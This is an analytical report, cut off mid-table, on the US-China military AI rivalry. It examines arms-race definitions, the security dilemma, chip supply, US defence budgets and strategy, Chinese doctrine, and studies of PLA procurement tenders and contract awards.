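# The US-China Military AI Arms Race: Military Build-up, Dependence on Chips, and the Case for Cooperation

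## What counts as military AI and as an arms race

The United States and China are both building artificial intelligence (AI) into their armed forces. Each wants software that can sort surveillance footage faster than human analysts, propose plans to commanders, steer drones without a pilot, and attack or defend computer networks. Much of this depends on advanced chips that neither country makes entirely by itself. Politicians, generals and journalists often call the rivalry an arms race. Pete Hegseth, who heads the US defence department (which took the name Department of War in 2025), has asserted that military AI will be a race and "therefore speed wins". Lawfare, a US website on law and national security, quotes him in an article that disputes the race framing. People disagree about the label partly because they disagree about the facts and partly because they mean different things by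 "military AI" and "arms race".

### Four uses of military AI

Military AI means any use of AI by armed forces, and much of it involves no weapon. Steene and Jenks (2023), who both advise the US military, comment on a set of voluntary US guidelines in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. They read the term to include weapons, aids for commanders and intelligence fusion, but also payroll, accounting and software that helps decide which soldiers are promoted. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications for International Peace* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), a study from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, also has separate headings for logistics, training and office administration. Four other uses bear more directly on the rivalry between the United States and China, and they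 are close to the list in the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2020), a briefing for members of the US Congress.

In intelligence analysis, software looks through more material than people can. The usual example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in April 2017. Its analysts had millions of hours of video to review. According to a Department of Defense article, the project's engineers first concentrated on 38 classes of object that the military needed to detect, especially in the war against Islamic State. The team started with six people. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that its tools soon reached the battlefield, whereas most defence purchases take years or decades to arrive.

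A decision support system goes further by gathering data and proposing an assessment, a target or a plan to a commander. Persi Paoli and colleagues describe a planning program that simulates many versions of a mission, within limits its operators set on geography, time and tolerance for harm to civilians. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* cites reports from war zones that armed forces increasingly use such software in decisions about force. A person still makes the choice, at least formally, but the software can suggest options faster than any human staff. Steene and Jenks warn of automation bias, the habit of over-trusting a machine and approving its recommendations without much thought.

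Autonomous vehicles and weapons act in the physical world. Sea Hunter, an uncrewed American ship, can sail for long periods with nobody aboard and steer itself in and out of port. Such a vehicle need not be armed. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Narrow versions are already in service. The defence analyst Paul Scharre notes in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that ships, bases and vehicles rely on automation to stop incoming rockets and missiles, because the engagement is too fast for people. Extending such machine control to wider areas of war would be a much larger step.

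Cyber and information operations take place in software. An AI program can help defend a military network by watching its traffic and flagging behaviour that looks like an intruder's, and similar tools can search an adversary's systems for flaws to attack. Information operations target people. For example, an army might use a language model to write thousands of social media posts in a language few of its soldiers speak.

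A system can move from one of these uses to another. Maven began with video analysis, and its current form, the Maven Smart System, supports strikes. Such changes make totals of military AI projects hard to interpret. A ministry that announces hundreds of projects may also be counting payroll software alongside target recognition, so the total is of little use unless the projects are sorted by use.

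### Three tests for an arms race

A classic definition of an arms race comes from the political scientist Samuel Huntington, whose *Arms Races* (1958) describes it as a "progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments" by two states or coalitions, resulting from conflicting purposes or mutual fears. He counted 13 arms races, from the naval rivalry between France and England that began in 1840 to the nuclear rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. The increase can be in quality as well as quantity, which matters for AI because better software can improve an old aircraft without adding to the number of aircraft.

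Two decades later Michael Wallace, whose definition Scharre adopts, required abnormal growth in the military spending of both rivals at once, caused by the rivalry itself. He also required that the two have roughly comparable capabilities and that each one's foreign and defence policies depend heavily on the other's. Scharre accepts that the United States and China arguably meet these last two conditions. Three questions remain in doubt and can be tested against evidence: whether the build-up is fast, whether each country is reacting to the other, and whether the purpose is military.

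Wallace measured a fast build-up by the growth of defence budgets, which had historically been 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation but exceeded 10 percent in arms races and sometimes reached 20 to 25. Other scholars set different thresholds or give no figure, but most require growth well beyond ordinary modernisation. Analysts can count ships and ballistic missiles, but AI is harder to measure because it may be used in a radar, a supply depot and a missile at the same time, and budgets seldom list it separately. Scharre judged in 2021 that American spending on military AI was far too small to qualify, but his judgment needs checking against the five years of budgets since then.

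Mutual reaction means that each side arms because of what the other does. Huntington excluded weapons that a state builds to help its industry or reduce unemployment, or because it thinks it needs them whatever others do. He held that the growth of the US Navy in the 1880s and 1890s was not part of an arms race for that reason. Two countries buying AI in the same year is therefore weak evidence of a race, since the technology may simply have become good enough that year. The memo that founded Maven, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), gives both kinds of reason in its first paragraph. It cites the need to keep an advantage over "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors" and the wish to exploit recent advances in the field. A plan that names a rival's system, or a purchase made in response to one, would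 be stronger evidence, but it would have to be found on both sides.

Most talk of an "AI race" ignores whether the AI has a military purpose. Private companies account for the bulk of AI investment, and *AI and Arms Races*, a commentary from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), observes that the leading firms are driven by profit and are not building weapons. A data centre that serves an office chatbot is not an armament, though competition over it may still matter to national power. Huntington noted that seventeenth-century states competed to accumulate gold and silver, which they could later turn into armies, and he saw this as a rough equivalent of later arms races. Competition for the larger AI industry looks more like that rivalry than like a race to build battleships, at least until the armed forces start to draw on what the industry makes.

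### The security dilemma

Two states can arm against each other even if neither wants to attack. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard explanation. Many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. This is rarely a problem inside a country, where a householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but it is common between countries. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open. When Germany began to build a powerful fleet, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, saw a threat to Britain's survival, because a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while a British victory at sea would not help Britain reach Berlin. Jervis thinks Grey was half right, because the British often overlooked that their own fleet could seize Germany's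 colonies and cut off its trade at any time.

Goodwill does not dissolve the problem. Jervis explains why with a story from Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. One who runs off after a rabbit gets a small meal and leaves the rest with nothing. Put in terms of arms, every state ranks the outcomes in the same order:

1. Everyone disarms.
2. It stays armed while the others disarm.
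3. Everyone arms.
4. It disarms while the others stay armed.

All states agree that the best outcome is for none of them to arm. But a state that doubts its neighbour will arm anyway, because it would fare worst if it held back and its neighbour armed. This doubt is reasonable, because no world authority enforces promises and a government that is peaceful today cannot bind its successors.

Scharre applies this to the speed of war. Suppose the People's Liberation Army (PLA, China's armed forces) automates part of its air defence so that it reacts in seconds. American commanders fear losing any exchange in which their own people stop to deliberate, so they automate more of theirs, and the PLA responds by automating further. Neither side has gained an advantage, and both have less human control over when and how a fight escalates. The case is hypothetical, but it doesn't require anyone to be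 aggressive or foolish.

It is much harder to tell whether a real rivalry works this way. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, argues that behaviour alone seldom settles it, because the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or from fear of loss. Historians have to go to the archives, and even then they disagree about the First World War. The answer matters for policy because restraint and reassurance can help both sides if fear drives them, but restraint endangers one side if the other is determined to expand. The relevant archives on the United States and China are closed, so anyone arguing for cooperation has to do so without knowing which situation the two countries are in.

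### From chip to weapon

Most military AI starts in civilian industry, with the production of chips. Typically one company designs a chip, another manufactures it in a plant that costs billions of dollars, and others supply high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor and supplies data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. Data centre operators then connect thousands of these chips. The processing power they provide is called compute.

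An AI developer uses that compute to train a model, feeding it enormous amounts of text, images or video and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs are good. Training the most capable models is very expensive, but copying them costs almost nothing. Some developers keep the parameters private and sell access to the model. Others publish them, creating open-weight models that anyone, including a foreign army, can download and run.

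To turn the model into a military product, a contractor or military laboratory may train it again on specialised data such as radar images, connect it to sensors and command networks, and test it. Persi Paoli and colleagues note that military data are often scarce, incomplete or biased, and that a system that works in the desert may not work in snow. The product then needs its own chips to run on, which may be in server racks at a headquarters or in a single small processor aboard a drone.

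The same chip can train a shopping assistant or a target recogniser. CEPA's point that the leading firms are not building weapons holds well enough at the start of the route from chip to military use, but much less well at the end. Court filings in June 2026 revealed that a version of Grok, the chatbot model from Elon Musk's xAI, ran inside the Maven Smart System during American operations against Iran. In China, private technology companies sell AI to the PLA, and the state encourages these sales under a policy called military-civil fusion, which moves technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. A government that wants to slow a rival's military AI has reason to act early on the route, where a few companies make physical goods that customs officers can stop.

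### The rivalry since 2017

Both governments made AI a matter of national strategy in 2017. The Pentagon founded Maven in April. In July China's State Council, its cabinet, issued a national plan to make the country the world's leading centre of AI by 2030, with a core industry worth about $150 billion. The plan also called for civilian and military developers to share their results. In October 2022 the United States began to require licences to export to China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, citing Chinese military use as a main reason. Washington has revised the controls several times since. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. Competition continued, and in January 2026 a Pentagon memo called for an "AI-first" fighting force.

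### What outsiders can see

Researchers can study this rivalry through open evidence. Governments publish plans and budgets, military units issue tenders (public requests for bids), and military researchers publish papers. Journalists, soldiers and court records describe some systems in exercises and in war. Companies and analysts report on chip production, prosecutors and regulators produce records of enforcement against chip smuggling, and states sign agreements. Scholars also use formal models to work out what rivals would do under stated assumptions, but these models contain no observations of real armies.

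All of these leave out secret programmes, which may well include the most important ones. The United States also discloses more than China. The Pentagon publishes long budget documents that list individual programmes, Congress questions officials in public, and American courts force the disclosure of facts, as they did with Grok. China publishes a total for its defence budget with little detail, and it has no independent legislature or press to demand more from the PLA. A simple count of known programmes will therefore tend to make the American lead look larger than it is. When no Chinese counterpart to an American system is known, it may not exist or it may be secret.

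The United States and China are both most secretive about their nuclear weapons. Several nuclear-armed states have said they have no plans to use AI in nuclear decisions, but Persi Paoli and colleagues warn that nuclear systems are so complex and secret that any detailed account of how AI would affect them is partly speculation.

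## What both governments plan and spend

Plans and budgets are the easiest of these records to obtain, at least for the United States. They show what leaders want and how much they are willing to spend on it. They are poor evidence of what soldiers have, because a ministry can announce a project, fund only part of it and later drop it.

### The American strategy of January 2026

The current American plan is *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), a memo that Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026. He ordered the whole department to become "AI-first" and chose seven "pace-setting projects". In Swarm Forge, elite units and technology companies compete to find new ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network develops AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying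 out a strike. Ender's Foundry builds simulations. Open Arsenal aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons within hours. Project Grant concerns deterrence, though the memo gives it only one line and little detail. GenAI.mil gives commercial AI models to the department's three million soldiers and civilians, and Enterprise Agents automates office work.

The rules in the memo may matter more than the projects. Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in military use within 30 days of public release. A new board can waive any requirement that is not in statute. Officials who refuse to give the department's AI office data it requests must justify the refusal within seven days, and exercises that make no real use of AI face a funding review. Within 180 days, contracts for AI services had to permit "any lawful use", which stops suppliers from forbidding military uses that the law allows.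 Hegseth accepts that this adds risk, but he considers moving too slowly more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend.

Dated orders to named officials are better evidence of intent than a speech, but they don't show whether anyone complied or what the projects delivered.

The memo is surprisingly weak evidence that the United States is reacting to China. Hegseth calls military AI a race several times and an "AI arms race" once, but in the unclassified text he names no rival country or foreign system. He writes only of "adversaries" and says that commercial innovation in the US private sector fuels the race. The classified annex may be more specific.

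### Requested, appropriated and spent

The US president requests a sum for defence, and Congress then appropriates money, usually a different amount, which the Defense Department may commit. The department obligates the money when it signs contracts, and the Treasury pays as the work gets done. A separate law, the National Defense Authorization Act, sets policy and recommends amounts but provides no money.

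Most defence money is discretionary, meaning Congress votes on it every year. The Trump administration has also relied on mandatory money, which Congress approves outside the yearly bills through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a law by simple majority. Most of the American AI request for 2027 depends on mandatory money.

For fiscal year 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy. The department had never before given autonomy its own category, so there are no official totals from earlier years for comparison (Defense Daily, *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*). About $9.4 billion of the request was for uncrewed and remotely operated aircraft. Many of these have a human pilot on the ground, so an unknown part of the total has little to do with AI. Such a total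 is hard to check even with all the documents open (Sherman, 2025, *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*).

The amount Congress approved for AI in response is harder to trace. Forecast International's *Analyzing the Final FY26 Defense Appropriations Bill* (2026) lists $3.7 billion that Congress added for early-stage research, but that sum covers new materials, hypersonic engines, drone defences and sensors as well as AI. Congress also added $381 million for projects of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology.

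In the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026), the Pentagon requests $1.45 trillion for fiscal year 2027, 44 percent more than in 2026. That includes $58.5 billion for AI and joint command networks and $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems. The request also includes $53.6 billion for "Drone Dominance", but $39.2 billion of this is already counted in the $54 billion.

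The headline figures also cover much more than AI software. Of the $58.5 billion, $46 billion is for an "AI Arsenal" of government-owned computing in secure data centres, with commercial capacity for surges. Another $6.8 billion would fit AI into existing equipment and office systems. Maven Smart System and a related network for directing fire get $2.3 billion, and research on AI itself gets $2.2 billion. Software is also a small part of the drone money. According to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), $16.9 billion would go to uncrewed systems, $14.4 billion to defences against them and $13.5 billion to logistics. The software that lets the machines work together gets $4.5 billion, about 8 percent of the total. Another $2.4 billion goes to "AI-enabled deterrence", whose details are classified.

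All of the $46 billion requested for the AI Arsenal and the $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance is mandatory funding, which needs a new reconciliation law. By late November 2026, Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported that Republican lawmakers saw that law's prospects reaching a dead end, with Democrats due to take control of both chambers in January. Congress had not finished the regular appropriations bills either, and the government was running on stopgap funding that would expire on 11 December.

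The Pentagon has requested far more for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which tests drones with US commandos, than congressional appropriators have proposed. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) put the group's 2026 budget at $225.9 million and the 2027 request at $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much. The House Appropriations Committee approved $1 billion, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of that chamber's bill, lists an additional $3 billion for the group. Either sum would be more than four times the group's 2026 budget.

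The senators objected to how the drones were funded, not to the drones themselves. In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, they argue that companies will not invest in new factories based on one-time money, and complain that such money moves slowly. Almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 reconciliation law, the department had obligated only 50 percent of the funds. An enacted sum can therefore overstate what has reached contractors, especially when it comes through reconciliation.

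These totals allow a rough check against Wallace's threshold for an arms race, which is budget growth above 10 percent a year after inflation. The money available to the Pentagon rose by 17 percent before inflation from 2025 to 2026, from $861.9 billion to $1,009.1 billion, and the 2027 request would add a further 44 percent. But if reconciliation fails and Congress grants the full $1.1 trillion in discretionary money, the 2027 rise would be 9 percent before inflation. Whether the United States exceeds the threshold in 2027 therefore depends mostly on the reconciliation bill, which in November seemed to have no chance of passing. The totals also cover all military spending, including barracks, submarines and missile defence.

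### The planned drone command

Hegseth also wants to bring drone efforts now spread across the armed forces under a single headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer. He announced the plan on 30 September 2026. As a first step, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* had put the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and the Pentagon's counter-drone task force under one manager in July.

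*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page memo of 30 November that sets the timetable for the command. The two officials running the preparations were to send instructions to the forces by 4 December and confer with Congress on the command's powers by the end of the month. The Pentagon plans to recommend a commander to President Trump by 7 January 2027, and the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. Its mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive weapons with cheap ones.

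Sources disagree about how much of this needs Congress. Vincent writes that a new combatant command requires authorisation in statute. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the president can create the command under existing law, as Trump did with Space Command in 2019, if he notifies Congress within 60 days. The Senate would have to confirm the commander, and the power to hold a budget and buy equipment might need new legislation. Without that power, the army, navy and air force would probably keep control of most drone purchases. If Congress does nothing, the memo's fallback is for Hegseth to delegate what authority he has.

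The Senate Armed Services Committee has drafted its own version, a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with a budget line but narrower purchasing powers. The Pentagon has set deadlines for its command but has not yet established it. In early December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described backing in Congress as shaky.

### China's road to intelligentized war

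Chinese planners divide the PLA's modernization into three overlapping stages. A mechanized force fights with tanks, aircraft and ships. In an informatized force, sensors and networks connect these machines so that they share data and strike precisely. An intelligentized force adds AI throughout its weapons, command and logistics. Informatization has shaped Chinese military thought since the 1990s, after American precision weapons defeated Iraq in 1991. In its 2019 defence white paper, the Chinese government wrote that AI and big data were entering military use at an accelerating pace, but it still treated intelligentized warfare as emerging.

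A year later the language was firmer. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) finds a decisive turn in the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a book from China's National Defense University that treats intelligentized warfare as the dominant form of future conflict. Such a book shapes what officers learn and which projects seem respectable, but it doesn't fund equipment, and a doctrine can precede the equipment it assumes by many years.

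Two further concepts explain what the PLA wants AI for. In system destruction warfare, PLA theorists picture a modern military as a system of sensors, communications, command posts, weapons and supply lines. The attacker tries to paralyse this system by breaking its most important connections, without having to destroy every unit. To do this, the attacker must identify those connections before the enemy repairs or moves them.

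The PLA has proposed a way of fighting called multi-domain precision warfare, which the Pentagon described in its 2022 report to Congress on the Chinese military. A network would gather data from many sensors, and software using AI and big data would search it for the key weak points in the American operational system. Forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks would then strike those points together. AI's role is to find targets quickly, which is close to what the Pentagon wants from Maven and its joint command networks.

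The Pentagon describes a Chinese concept aimed at the American way of fighting, which is stronger evidence of mutual reaction than anything in Hegseth's memo. The PLA also paid close attention to the Third Offset Strategy, a Pentagon effort of the mid-2010s to gain an edge, particularly over China, through new technology such as AI. Some of the similarity between the two militaries' concepts could still come from the technology itself.

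The American view of China's progress is harder to weigh. In its December 2025 report to Congress, the Pentagon judged that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027, the year of the PLA's centenary. The Pentagon is required by law to submit this report and has access to intelligence that outside researchers lack, but it also asks Congress for money to counter China. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* is more reserved about AI. It says nobody can accurately measure from open information how far the PLA has integrated AI into its forces. It also finds that PLA researchers see AI-enabled command as the next development, which it describes as distant.

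### What the PLA's newspaper repeats, and the data problem

Chinese doctrine also consistently gives human commanders the final say over AI. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, studied the PLA Daily, the newspaper of the Central Military Commission, which heads China's armed forces. From more than 145,000 articles published between January 2018 and June 2026, Lim selected about 57,000 on AI, command or party control and searched their full text for phrases such as "the commander decides". The number of articles that gave a human commander the final say over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025.

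That is a 3.4-fold increase, but the paper was also writing far more about AI. Articles mentioning it rose from 967 to 2,513, and those connecting AI with command roughly tripled. Relative to the latter, the reassurance became only slightly more common, perhaps by a tenth or so. Lim's more careful claim, that growing enthusiasm for AI has not crowded out the message, holds up well. Lim acknowledges other limits to the count. Keyword counts measure how often a phrase appears, and a paper that prints only authorised material cannot show what officers privately think. A stock phrase in a newspaper is also not a legal commitment.

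Lim contrasts this message with the purges of the PLA's leadership. On 24 January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff, the last two men at the top with substantial operational experience. According to CSIS's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military*, only one of the six generals who joined the commission in 2022 remains, and his career was in discipline and personnel. The PLA is losing experienced commanders while insisting that they are irreplaceable. Other analysts, working from Chinese procurement requests, have suggested that the leadership may hope AI will make up for weak officers.

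Lim doubts this can work because decision support systems that advise on readiness or supply depend on reports from units. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have reason to report what the leadership wants to hear. The software then uses their inflated figures, and its output looks to the commander like neutral analysis. This problem affects the kind of system that would compensate for poor commanders, but not every use of AI. A program that picks out ships in satellite images, for example, learns from sensor data that officers haven't edited.

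The newspaper's coverage partly supports this. Lim found about 340 articles that link AI to the quality of its data, so the PLA clearly knows that bad data produce bad models. References to fabricated data rose from six in all of 2025 to 24 in the first half of 2026, and new disciplinary rules at the end of 2025 warned against "fabricated training results". But no article connected pressure from the purges to the data used for military AI. Either nobody in the PLA has seen the connection or nobody is allowed to print it, and Lim accepts that it is impossible to tell which from open sources.

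Lim's argument is plausible and has good evidence for its early steps, but Lim gives no example of a corrupted dataset or of a system that failed because of one. The purges could also improve the data if they led to more honest reporting. An analysis in the China Leadership Monitor concludes from biographical records that most of the purges are meant to clean up corrupt parts of the PLA before 2027. It also concludes that they have probably set back readiness by leaving posts empty or filled by less experienced people. The National Bureau of Asian Research expects the PLA to use simulated battles both to train troops who have never fought and to produce data for a future "command brain". Simulated data would not depend on reports from units, though the simulation would still need someone's assessment of how good those units are.

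### Comparing the totals

The estimates that people quote most often when they compare the two countries measure different things.

| Estimate | United States | China | What it covers | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIPRI, for 2025 | $954 billion | $336 billion | All military spending | Independent institute, partly funded by the Swedish government |
| Pentagon, for 2024 | none given | $304–377 billion | All military spending | Report that the US Congress requires |
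| Long Term Strategy Group, for 2024 | about $152 billion | $158 billion | Procurement only | US consultancy that has held Pentagon contracts |
| Georgetown University researchers, for 2020 | none given | over $1.6 billion a year | PLA purchases of AI-related equipment | Research centre founded with a philanthropic grant |

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) tries to record what governments spent in a calendar year, so its American figure is well below the sums in the 2027 request. For China, it starts from the official budget, about $250 billion in 2025, and adds estimates for items that Beijing leaves out, such as the paramilitary police and part of military research. It then converts yuan to dollars at market exchange rates, which understates what China's spending buys because soldiers and shipyard workers cost less there.

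The Long Term Strategy Group estimates that China spends about $158 billion on procurement, about $6 billion more than the United States. China could do this with a total budget about a third the size because the United States spends heavily on pay, health care and distant bases. Still, the Chinese figure looks high. The Chinese government reported in its 2019 white paper that equipment made up about 41 percent of its 2017 defence spending, and that category included research and repairs as well as purchases. The same share would be about $95 billion of the official 2024 budget, or about $129 billion of SIPRI's estimate for that year. Reaching $158 billion requires assuming that the equipment share has grown, that more money lies outside the budget, or that a yuan buys more than the market exchange rate implies. Any of these might be right, but the $6 billion gap is much smaller than the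 uncertainty in the Chinese figure.

For Wallace's test, growth in spending matters more than its size. China's official budget rose 7.2 percent in each of the years 2023, 2024 and 2025, with inflation near zero. SIPRI estimates that Chinese spending grew about 7 percent from 2024 to 2025. Both rates fall short of Wallace's threshold. SIPRI's estimate of American spending was lower for 2025 than the $997 billion it had reported for 2024. Total spending in 2025 does not qualify, because both rivals have to pass the test.

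A comparison of AI spending alone would be more useful, but no reliable one exists. The closest Chinese figure, in the last line of the table, is based on PLA purchase records from 2020, before the current generation of language models, and is out of date. It covers contracts that Chinese units signed for equipment that researchers could identify from public records. It is not directly comparable with the $58.5 billion American figure, which is the Pentagon's request for 2027 and includes data centres and command networks.

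More recent Chinese data would not solve this problem, because defence budgets leave out civilian investment. Hegseth's strategy includes drawing on the hundreds of billions of dollars that private companies are investing in American AI, and the PLA benefits from China's strong civilian AI industry. If a company spends billions training a model that an army then licenses, the defence budget includes only the licence fee.

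## What Chinese military tenders and research papers show

The PLA's purchasing records show what it wants AI for in much more detail than its budget, which reveals almost nothing about this. Units publish tenders that describe a product, often with a deadline, and later publish award notices that name the winner and usually the price. Military researchers also publish papers and apply for patents on things they have built or only designed.

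*Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, examined generative AI (software that produces text or images) in Chinese military intelligence. Haver compared research papers, patent applications and purchase records with the military press and contractors' advertising. A patent application shows only that somebody designed a tool. If a unit then issues a tender for something similar, and a contractor claims to have delivered it, there is stronger evidence that the PLA uses it. Haver concludes only that the PLA has "likely" bought generative AI for intelligence work, and warns that sellers have a reason to exaggerate how well their products perform.

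*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a study for the Washington think tank the Jamestown Foundation, reports that the PLA's procurement platform posts around 25,000 notices a day. Few of them concern AI, so researchers first have to find the relevant ones.

### How CSET filtered the tenders

The most detailed reading of the tenders is *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It draws on a large set of PLA procurement documents dated January 2023 to December 2024. The researchers used Chinese keywords and a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, to identify more than 9,000 documents that concerned AI. The model also translated these into English and extracted each project's main details, and the researchers checked part of its work by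 hand. They then read a large subset themselves, looking for requests that dealt with command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, and compared the translations with the Chinese text. They left most requests for robots, autonomous vehicles, chips and satellites to later studies.

CSET's figure of 9,000 depends on a broad definition that covers anything that may involve developing or deploying AI, including data collection and hardware that could support it. CSET reused the method of its earlier study, whose keywords for project titles include "server", "data" and "experiment". Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025), a summary from a company that sells such analysis to defence agencies, counts only 1,617 tenders since 2020. Datenna found them by searching its 850,000 procurement records for two Chinese words that mean roughly "smart"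 and "intelligent". Both totals are valid counts, but they don't measure how much AI the PLA is buying. The size of Datenna's collection is also hard to reconcile with Jamestown's figure of 25,000 new notices a day on one platform, which would pass 850,000 in five weeks. Either Datenna holds a small part of the record or the two are counting different things.

Probasco and colleagues chose not to count the tenders by task or technique. Some requests are too vague to classify and others combine several tasks, so they thought such numbers would mislead. That choice is defensible, but when they write of "many" requests about submarines, readers have to trust their impression. Readers also can't check the originals, because the documents are no longer online. The researchers omit references to individual tenders because the material is sensitive, though they invite questions about their sources.

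The sample is also skewed. It contains nothing classified, and CSET found no requests for major weapons. The PLA seems to publish these tenders partly to reach commercial companies that have never worked for it, so they probably over-represent what such companies can supply. Tenders also show only what the PLA asked for, and Probasco and colleagues don't know how many of the requests led to a working system, or to one that soldiers adopted.

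None of these studies applies the same filter to American solicitations. The Pentagon may have issued more AI-related requests than the PLA over the same two years, or fewer, so the Chinese total alone cannot show which country is ahead.

### What the PLA asks for

Many requests are for decision support. Some units want software that gathers news, social media posts and business data and predicts social unrest, political tension or natural disasters. Others want help running a battle. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once, presumably drones, over distances of more than 200 miles. Most targeting requests concern finding, identifying and tracking a target, and a few concern assessing damage after a strike. Few deal with the decision to attack.

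Many of the requests concern the sea. Units asked for software that recognises submarines by their sound, better torpedo homing, and three-dimensional images of small underwater objects. They also asked for large amounts of background data on ocean noise, salinity and temperature at different depths. Temperature and salinity affect how sound travels through water, and a program that has learned the normal sounds of a stretch of sea is more likely to detect a submarine there. Several requests were for models of routine surface traffic, built from the position signals that most vessels broadcast. Fishing fleets and weather forecasters can use much of the same data, but Probasco and colleagues assume a military or security purpose because the buyer is the PLA.

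For space operations, units asked for algorithms to calculate a satellite's orbit, detect changes in it, and let satellites in low orbit observe those above them. The evidence here is thinner because the tenders are short, and an "algorithm" for calculating orbits may be ordinary physics with no AI in it. The Chinese word that CSET translates as "target" can also mean any object that a sensor detects.

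The requests for deepfakes (synthetic video, audio or images of real people) are more explicit. One unit wanted a system to collect video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages into a searchable "fake sample library". Operators could then put faces from the library onto people in other videos. Another request was for portable deepfake equipment to use in Tibet. The PLA also wants to detect other people's fakes. One tender for a detection module specified four detection models and three sets of test data.

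Surveillance requests range from guarding a base to monitoring people's phones. One security system was to have more than 1,000 cameras, over 250 drones and over 130 pairs of translation glasses. One unit wanted to store at least five million faces, far more than the number of soldiers in the PLA. Another wanted to screen the online activity of thousands of people for signs of gambling or of software that gets around China's internet controls. CSET cannot tell whether the people being monitored would be soldiers, civilians or both. Checking for gambling makes sense for an army worried that its personnel could be blackmailed, but the same tool could also be used on civilians.

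CSET concludes that the PLA is emphasising ways to counter American military advantages, especially in submarines and space. This is better evidence on whether the two countries are reacting to each other than a general speech about rivalry, because somebody budgeted money for these projects. But none of the requests that CSET quotes names an American weapon, and any navy that expected to face quieter submarines than its own would want much the same things. It is also hard to say how strong the emphasis is without a count by task.

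Some of CSET's inferences go beyond what the documents show. One request was for AI to test the strength of encryption methods and mentioned "MISTY", probably a standard that the Japanese government used from 2003 to 2013. Probasco and colleagues suggest that the PLA may want to read old encrypted messages it has collected. That's possible, but they acknowledge that such tests would also help China secure its own networks.

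Most of the requests have small budgets, and many require delivery within three to six months. Probasco and colleagues take this to mean that the PLA is experimenting, buying cheap prototypes and expecting some to fail. That explanation fits a request for a new kind of drone-control software better than it fits requests for cameras, servers and other goods that suppliers already stock, where short deadlines are normal. Many tenders also require bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which would be an odd rule if the PLA only wanted to find new ideas.

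### Who wins the contracts

The award notices are firmer evidence than the tenders because they record a decision to buy. They are also the best available test of military-civil fusion, a policy that aims to share technology between industry and the armed forces and to make state-owned defence companies compete for contracts. From 1978, Chinese policy encouraged defence companies to make civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping has since made it central to defence policy.

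An earlier CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), covers 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. The notices name 1,560 winners, and the study closely examines the 338 that won at least two contracts. Of these, 243, or nearly three quarters, are nontraditional vendors, meaning companies that do not report state ownership. About a quarter of the notices give no price. The rest divide by price as follows.

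| Type of supplier | Suppliers with two or more contracts | Total of contracts with a price | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

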